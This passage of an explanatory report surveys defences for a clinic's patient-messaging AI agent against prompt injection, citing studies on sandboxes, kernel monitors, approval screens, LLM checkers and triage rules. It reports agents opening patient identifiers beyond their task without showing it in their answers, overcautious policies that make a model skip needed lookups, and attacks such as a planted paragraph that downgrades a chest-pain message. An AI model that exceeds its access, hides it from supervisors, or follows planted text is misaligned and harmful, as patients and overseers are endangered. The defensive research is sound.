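*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a set of such limits for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The paper reports on a system the company itself was building, and Maiti is vice-president of trust at Commure and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. The agents could run commands on their own machines, so a hijacked one could do more than the clinic's agent could if hijacked.

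The design has four layers. A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on. A credential proxy, a small program that runs beside the agent, holds the passwords and access keys. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. Network rules allow each agent to contact only the services on its own list. The last layer labels untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the four because it is the only one that depends on the model doing as it is told.

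The proxy prevents an attacker from stealing a key and using it elsewhere. A hijacked agent can still make bad requests through the proxy, which is the confused deputy problem again, so the proxy also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. The network lists have a similar gap, because one type of agent is allowed to contact Slack and Telegram and could leak data in a message on either service.

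Maiti measured how the machines were configured. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 access keys in one agent's startup file, another key exposed on a second machine, and two files of credentials that any user of the machine could read. The company fixed all four problems that day. Six of the nine machines had no significant findings. The audit took place two days after the third round of hardening, so even a team working on security had left keys exposed. A clinic should probably expect to find exposed keys on its own machines.

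According to Maiti, labelling untrusted text reduced compliance with injected instructions in testing, but the paper gives no figures and reports no test attacks on the other three layers. Its claim to cover nine of eleven known attack patterns is based on matching each pattern to a layer rather than on test results. The complete design was still a "migration target", and at the latest stage in use, the agents had neither the proxy nor the individual network lists. The paper describes 90 days of hardening, but the three stages it dates span 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March.

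The auditor was itself an AI agent with access to all nine machines, which Maiti acknowledges made it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company stopped the auditor from altering its own audit trail. Maiti suggests exploring the use of an ordinary scanning program, which could look for exposed keys without the risk of prompt injection.

### Limits in the operating system

The operating system can enforce some limits on the agent. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) built Argus, which checks these operations on Linux without any change to the agent's code (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*).

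Argus works from the task as the user typed it:

1. It lists the files and sites that the task names and what the user asked to do with each. A model helps with the list, but Argus discards any permission to change or delete a file that it can't match to the user's own words.
2. It lets the agent read files and work in the task's own folder, and it pauses riskier operations, such as sending data or changing files elsewhere.
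3. Fixed rules approve a paused operation if it fits the list. If they can't, a small language model judges whether the task requires it.
4. If the model doesn't approve the operation with enough confidence, Argus stops only the command responsible, and the agent can try another way of finishing the task.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. Once a command has opened a file of passwords, for example, the fixed rules let it send data only to destinations that the user named.

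Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with agents that ran real commands. They tried each attack five times and counted it as successful if any try worked.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

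The improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly overstated because the attack success rate with Argus includes 15 scenarios that the rate without it leaves out, and Argus stopped the attacks in all 15. Over the scenarios common to both, attack success with Argus was 44.1%. In ordinary use, Argus reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

Argus's protection varied widely by kind of attack, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack that tried to run the attacker's commands, but 80% of attacks delivered through search results still worked. An unexpected program is easy to spot from the kernel when it starts, but reading a file or fetching a page looks much the same in an attack as in legitimate work. The small language model has to decide in those cases, so the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

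In the clinic, Argus would protect the server better than it would protect patients. It could stop a hijacked agent from uploading the server's password file. But a request to the booking system is a permitted connection no matter which appointment it moves, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations. The booking and records systems have to enforce limits on which patients and fields the agent can access, because only they can tell one patient's record from another's.

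### Records that the answer never mentions

Even with access to only one patient's record, an agent can open more of it than its task needs. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave agents five clinical tasks that required no identifying details, such as staging kidney disease, and four that required some, such as confirming a date of birth. A separate tool returned the patient's name, address, insurance number and other identifiers, which the researchers had replaced with invented values they could search for in the agent's answer.

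One study used 100 synthetic patients and ran 22,000 trials for each model and phrasing, or 374,000 in all. The system prompt set no access policy in some trials and a mild or strict one in others. Across those three conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers it didn't need in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened them, and GPT-5.5 did in about 0.5% of trials without a policy and in none of the trials with one.

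The strict policy reduced unnecessary access by the three weaker models to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In 48% to 93% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, none of the identifiers appeared in the answer, so a supervisor who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong. Opening the identifiers did not clearly improve the answers.

After a false claim that someone had approved all tool calls, the three models opened identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% after a plain request. Software should therefore check its own records for approval and not accept a statement in the model's context as proof of it.

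Policies in the prompt can also keep a model from making necessary lookups. Under the mild policy, Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of required lookups. Reviewing each call before it ran worked better. When Opus reviewed calls that DeepSeek had proposed, it allowed none of the 1,356 unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6% of the 3,832 necessary ones. DeepSeek reviewing its own calls allowed 0.9% and blocked 1.3%. These are best-case figures, because Lee and colleagues gave the reviewers the same rule they had used to label the tasks. A plain program that applied the rule by task type made no mistakes. The redesigned clinic already knows the type of each enquiry, so it can leave the identifier tool disconnected whenever the type doesn't need it.

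The pressure in these trials came from the user's own message, and the trials did not test injected documents, so the rates don't predict how often an inbound attack would open a record. Real notes also mix names with clinical facts, which makes the two harder to separate than in the experiment.

One recommendation is to log each tool call with its purpose and task. The clinic should also log the text the model had read before the call, so that investigators can tell an injection from a mistake. The log will contain patients' data, so it needs its own access limits, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Reading the agent's replies is no substitute for the log, because an agent can carry out an injected action and still give a reply that looks normal, as Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?*.

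### When a person approves the action

The usual safeguard for useful but risky actions is to have a person approve each one, as Salesforce now requires by default for its agents' emails. The protection this gives depends heavily on what that person sees.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself shows that it breaks the user's rule.

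Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were improper.

| What the screen showed | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, original restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
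| The same facts, with the relevant history linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the improper requests. Real reviewers may well do worse, because about half the requests the volunteers saw were improper, while a receptionist might see only one a month and have little reason to stay alert. On these figures, requiring approval would cut the clinic's risk to about a quarter, whereas taking the recipient from the patient's record rules out a stranger's address.

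People also stop reading approval requests carefully when they are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

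Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic alternative, and the testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been more careless than a nurse would be with a patient's chart. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the testers had no more at stake at the start of a session than at the end. The same users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do read some requests, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge than a line of code.

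*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. Most approval requests in commercial products consist of one line of raw code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

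Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests, but it may also lead them to block less of an agent's overreach. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with no software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group had about 11 requests to answer instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action.

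The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. A clinic setting its agent's permissions should therefore use "never" wherever it can and not treat "ask" as the cautious choice.

Clinicians can also miss errors in AI-drafted replies. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct them adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went through without any edits, according to epocrates. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed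 to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Doctors may read more carefully when the patient is real, or the drafts in the pilots may have been worse.

An approval screen is least useful when the model that read the message also writes the summary. A doctor who relied on Doctronic's note, for example, would have been checking the attacker's claim against a note based on that claim. Hossain and colleagues take the facts on their screen from a separate recorder and ignore the agent's description of what it did. The clinic's screen should do the same, and show the original message, the exact action, the recipient, the data that would leave the clinic, and the old value beside the new one. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether staff can undo the action, which would be easy to add.

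Approving actions takes staff time, so the clinic has to limit how often it asks for approval. At 33 seconds each, approving an action for all 10,000 monthly messages would take about 92 hours, with about 450 requests each working day. If only one message in ten leads to a request, the work falls to about 9 hours a month and 45 requests a day, which several people can share.

### When another model checks the action

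A second model can check every action without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open models in this role on MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with physician-written tasks. The study started with 193 correct runs by an agent or a script and made 416 faulty copies, each with one inserted error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Each model judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

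The table shows how much the checkers' performance depended on the evidence. The middle column covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged. It gives the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged, so a checker that flagged everything would score zero.

| What the checker saw | Faulty minus correct runs flagged | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|
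| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 46 points | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 81 points | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 81 points | 6% |

When the checkers could see everything, they caught an average of 84% of the errors. They caught 98% of the wrong-patient errors but only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the chart. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, which is another reason to withhold the agent's account from whoever checks its work. MedGemma, the only medical model among the six, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none.

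Fixed rules caught different errors. They detected all 38 skipped laboratory checks, which the benchmark's own grader had accepted, but none of the wrong drug or test codes. The rules alone caught 71% of errors, a majority vote of the six models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combination. The rules could not raise a false alarm on the correct runs because Ghafouri had selected only runs that passed them. In a real clinic, the combination would probably flag more correct work than this test suggests.

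These were inserted errors, not attacks. Unlike a wrong dose, an injected message might contain text meant to persuade the checker to approve the action, which is a risk if the checker reads it. Hiding the message removes that risk, but then the checker can't verify that the patient asked for the change. One solution is to give the checker a quarantined reader's restricted output, so it can compare the action with an enquiry type and a date.

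Anthropic's August article has some evidence from real attacks, in tests the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the coding tool Codex, 19.0% of injections succeeded when the model had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models with the company's checker on, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the checker had almost nothing to stop.

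Because attacks are rare, most warnings from a second model are also false, as they were for message detectors. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of warnings would be real at the error rates of one of the two best checkers in Ghafouri's test. A second model is therefore more useful for holding an action for a person to review than for deciding alone, and it works best when limits on the agent have already ruled out the worst actions.

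### Permissions for the clinic

The clinic can let the agent perform an action automatically if a malicious message could at worst cause a nuisance that staff can fix. It should require approval for useful actions that depend on a judgement software can't make, and the patient is sometimes the best person to approve them. It should block all other actions through the permissions on the agent's login, because an instruction in the system prompt isn't enough. Staff can still perform the blocked actions themselves, using the checks they use now.

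| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put an enquiry in a staff queue | Automatic | The agent opens no record, and staff see the original message |
| Send the standard booking link | Automatic, with a rate limit | The text is fixed and contains no patient data |
| Ask for confirmation through the phone number on file | Automatic, with a limit per booking | A stranger can cause an unwanted text but can't see or change anything |
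| Move an appointment | Approved by the patient, through that phone | The patient knows whether the request is real, and the clinic can move it back |
| Send a reply that contains medical advice | Approved by a nurse or doctor who sees the original message | A wrong answer can cause harm before anyone corrects it |
| Issue a repeat prescription | Approved by the prescriber, from the chart and the original request | The decision needs clinical judgement |
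| Change a phone number or address on file | Approved by staff, after a separate identity check | Whoever controls the number receives later confirmations |
| Change an allergy, diagnosis or dose | Forbidden | Other clinicians may act on a false entry before anyone notices |
| Send records to an address given in a message | Forbidden | Nobody can recall the records afterwards |
| Search or export several patients' records | Forbidden | No single enquiry needs it, and one success could expose thousands of people |
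| Reset a portal password | Forbidden | A mistake could open a patient's whole account |
| Change the agent's own permissions, instructions or logs | Forbidden | A hijacked agent could remove the other limits and hide what it did |

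## What can a malicious message still do after reading and acting are separated?

A malicious message can still make the model's answer wrong. The redesigned clinic's reader has no tools, and the clinic's permissions rule out the worst actions, but staff rely on how the reader sorts each message. Content manipulation can falsify a summary, an urgency rating or a diagnosis even when every tool call is permitted.

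Suppose the clinic adds an urgency rating of routine, same day or emergency to the reader's fixed fields. A man writes through the portal to ask for more blood pressure tablets. He mentions that his chest has felt tight on the stairs since yesterday, and he pastes in a paragraph about the tablets from a website. Someone has planted text in that paragraph to make a model treat the message as routine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users can unknowingly copy in an attacker's text.

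A nurse would want to speak to this man at once. Instead, the reader returns "repeat prescription" and "routine", and the software puts his message in the prescriber's queue, where it may wait for two days. Both values are permitted, so the log looks normal even if he is having a heart attack.

### How this differs from a lie

People can deceive a clinic without prompt injection. If the man had written that he felt fine, a nurse would have treated his request as routine too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of risk in several of their designs. For example, a planted file might trick a model into counting it as an invoice, but the attacker could get the same result by supplying a real invoice.

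That comparison doesn't work for the man's message, because the message still says that his chest is tight. If a competent member of staff who read the whole message would have reached the same conclusion as the model, the sender has lied, and the clinic needs the checks it would use against any liar. Otherwise, the harm comes from using a model.

The model also makes the deception easier to repeat. The planted paragraph could affect every patient who copies it, even though its writer knows nothing about them. Staff also see the false conclusion as the system's own rating, as they did with the false dose in Doctronic's note.

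Ordinary remarks can influence a model as well. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases written by clinicians. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. The service made worse mistakes without any such pressure. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it rated the case as less urgent than it was, although 28 of those responses came from a single asthma scenario.

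Even when a system tracks where data came from, an agent's summary can repeat a planted instruction to an employee, who may carry it out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL, which does this tracking, checks the inputs to tools but not the agent's final response to a person.

### What least privilege left in place

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) measured how much of this risk remains after the redesign of a system that writes medical reports. For Covid-19 cases, the system also uses a program to classify chest X-rays and searches a reference collection for similar ones. In the original design, one agent had all the tools and data, and different users' requests shared one conversation. The redesign divides the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools for its part. A detector first screens the clinical text, and software blocks any call that is not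 on an agent's list of allowed calls.

Kearns ran 500 trials with invented patients and five small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes. The redesign eliminates one route, in which a logged-in user altered the request on its way to the server. That attack worked 59% of the time against the original. The success rate fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through poisoned reference records, and from 42% to 25% for attacks through free-text fields. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so the extra security did not make the system less useful.

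The results look very different when grouped by the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Trials of each design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through reference records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
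| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesign cut the combined success rate for the last three goals, which lie outside the report task, from 21.7% to 2.5%, and it disclosed no patient records. But 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. Sixteen scenarios had that aim, and each ran on five models, so 32 of 80 trials succeeded, or 40%. Kearns reports the same figure, down from 58.8% before the redesign. These attacks are the most likely to hurt a patient, and their success rate is more than twice the redesign's overall rate of 17.5%.

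In the logs, the model still attempted the injected call in six of the seven tool-misuse trials that the redesign fixed, and the software blocked it. The redesign helped mainly by blocking these calls and did little to make the models better at resisting the instructions. But writing a false diagnosis takes no extra permission, because writing the diagnosis is the agent's job.

The free-text fields most closely resemble a patient's message, and the redesign made almost no difference there. Attacks succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 23 before. Kearns suggests that reference records did less damage because they reached the report-writing agent only through another agent's structured output, while free text reached it directly. The logs aren't enough to confirm this, but it lends some support to the clinic's fixed fields. The most persistent attacks imitated clinical authority. Two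 that posed as doctors' notes got past the detector and worked on every model in both designs.

These rates are rough. The 30 free-text trials cover only six scenarios, each run once per model. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and was the only scorer, knowing which design had produced each report. Larger models might do better, but an attacker who adapted to the new defences would probably do more damage than these fixed attacks. Still, the gap between 2.5% and 40% is too wide for run-to-run variation to explain.

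### Why agreement among agents is weak evidence

A clinic might try to catch a manipulated conclusion by having several models discuss the case. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tests this with two systems in which copies of a model take the roles of different clinicians. MDAgents gives simple cases to one agent and harder ones to a team, while MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss each case until they agree.

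The researchers used 591 medical exam questions and added to the patient's record a passage that argued for a wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice. The last column shows results with a check they designed.

| System | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 3.7% |
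| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| One Llama model | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among agents helped a little with Qwen and made things worse with Llama. A vote corrects mistakes when the voters make them independently. If five agents each independently followed the injection 28.7% of the time, a majority would follow it in only about 15% of cases. Both systems did worse than that, though neither is a simple vote of five. Every agent reads the same record, so one passage can mislead most of them together. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

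Defences that look for instructions also missed much of the injected text, because it read like an ordinary clinical opinion. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, only reduced the attack success rate in MDAgents with Llama from 60.9% to 54.7%.

Yet the models could often recognise the bad advice when they considered it separately. When Sakib and colleagues had a model that had followed an injection compare the injected text with the patient's findings, it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of cases. Their check uses this ability:

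1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A second model decides whether any judgement supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a checker compares each judgement with the findings, without seeing the system's answer.
4. Software removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

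In one case, a newborn exposed to HIV needed preventive medication, but an injected note attributed to experts made MDAgents recommend reassurance. The findings didn't support the note, so the check removed it and MDAgents recommended the medication again. The check changed accuracy without an attack by less than one percentage point and costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

The check is less reliable against persistent attackers. An attacker that saw each answer and could rewrite its text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the check and 54% to 84% without it. A patient portal that never shows the sender the urgency rating would give attackers less to learn from. On the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, where models write free-text advice, the check only reduced harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%.

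The check can also discard good advice that the checker lacks the knowledge to confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised MDAgents' accuracy from 37% to 83% without the check, but accuracy was only 52% with it. A clinic could likewise lose a specialist's correct but unusual recommendation. Because the check doesn't verify the findings themselves, it can't catch a false symptom or an altered laboratory value. These results come from exam questions and benchmarks, which are shorter and tidier than a real patient's chart.

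### Confirming the facts elsewhere

For facts that exist in another system, Kearns proposes having software, rather than the model, copy them into the report. After the model had finished, the software would insert the X-ray program's result in place of whatever the model had written, and flag any of the model's statements that disagreed with it. Kearns has not tested this, but it should work well for test results, doses and allergies, provided that the source is independent of the message. It is also safer than having a model check the copying, since the checkers in Ghafouri's fault-injection study caught only about half of the misreported chart values.

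No record can confirm that a man's chest felt tight yesterday. His chart may show that he is 58 and has high blood pressure, which would make the symptom more worrying, but that helps only if the system has detected the symptom. The clinic could instead add separate checkboxes for chest pain and trouble breathing to the portal form. If the form sends the answers straight to the triage software without a model reading them, the planted paragraph can't change them.

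Filling in the form takes every patient a little time, including those who only want to ask about a bill. Some will tick the wrong box or give up. The clinic also can't list every dangerous symptom without making the form too long to use, so the boxes would cover only a few emergencies.

### Letting a clinician see the original

The clinic already attaches the original message to each task, but the rating determines who opens it and when. The man's message is in the prescriber's queue, and he may wait two days before someone reads about his chest. A nurse could read every message on arrival, but 10,000 messages a month at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, and the clinic would then have little reason to have a model sort them.

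A clinician who has both the original message and the model's conclusion may still accept the conclusion. According to PcMed Project, the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation had the patients' messages beside the AI drafts, but only one corrected every faulty draft, and 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in practice. Training in AI doesn't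 fully protect clinicians either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that flawed advice lowered the reasoning scores of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

Some evidence suggests that doctors rely on AI less in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who did not. This makes copying less of a concern, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with a manipulated report.

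Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors reasoned better when the screen showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and three other models' rating of how reliable its advice was in that case. But if those models read the same poisoned message, it could mislead them all in the same way, as happened with Sakib and colleagues' agents. It would be simpler to have the nurse choose an urgency level before seeing the model's. This would take longer, and correcting AI already takes time, as the title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) suggests.

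### Rules that can only raise urgency

Ordinary software can search the original message for dangerous symptoms and assign its own rating. The clinic then uses whichever rating is higher:

final urgency = max(model's rating, rule's rating)

If the rule treats any mention of a tight chest as an emergency, the man's message goes to a nurse immediately, whatever the reader returns, because the planted paragraph can add to his words but can't remove them. Along with the tick boxes, this remedy would probably have helped him most, because it works before anyone opens the message.

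The rule also protects against ordinary model errors. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice for warning symptoms. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified a warning sign and then explained it away. A fixed rule triggers on every match, but it will miss a symptom that the patient describes in words its developers didn't expect.

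The main drawback of matching on phrases is over-triage, which means treating a case as more urgent than it is. "No chest pain" contains the same phrase as a message about a real emergency, and so does a question about a father's chest pain ten years ago. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies of such tools in real use, and all the tools used fixed rules or decision trees. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%, though the studies defined these errors differently.

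Suppose 2,000 of the clinic group's 10,000 monthly messages describe symptoms. At those rates, between 160 and 580 of them would be needlessly classified as urgent. If a nurse spent five minutes on each, that would take 13 to 48 hours a month, and patients with real emergencies might wait longer. Automatic replies would shift some of the burden to patients and other services. In one of the studies, 60% of people whom an app had over-triaged intended to follow its advice.

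A sender can also exploit the rule by falsely claiming a dangerous symptom to get a faster answer, a lie that would work on a receptionist too. These drawbacks are worth accepting mainly because, as Ramaswamy and colleagues explain, under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of healthcare. The clinic should therefore let only a clinician lower a rating that the rule has raised.

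### Sampling the messages that look routine

The remaining dangerous messages are those that neither the model nor the rule marks as urgent. To find them, a nurse can re-rate a random sample of routine messages from the original text, without seeing the model's rating. Suppose that 9,000 messages a month are routine according to the system and that attackers have manipulated 10 of them. The chance that a sample of 500 includes at least one is:

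1 − (1 − 500/9,000)^10 ≈ 44%

At a minute each, this would take about eight hours. For a 95% chance, the nurse would have to read about 2,330 messages, which would take 39 hours. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every manipulated message she reads.

An audit at the end of the month would come too late for the man with the tight chest. Even a daily audit would probably miss him, because a sample of 500 would have only about a 6% chance of including his message. Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the system fails and for catching an attack that affects several patients. If the nurse finds the planted paragraph in one message, staff can search all the others for it and call the affected patients the same day.
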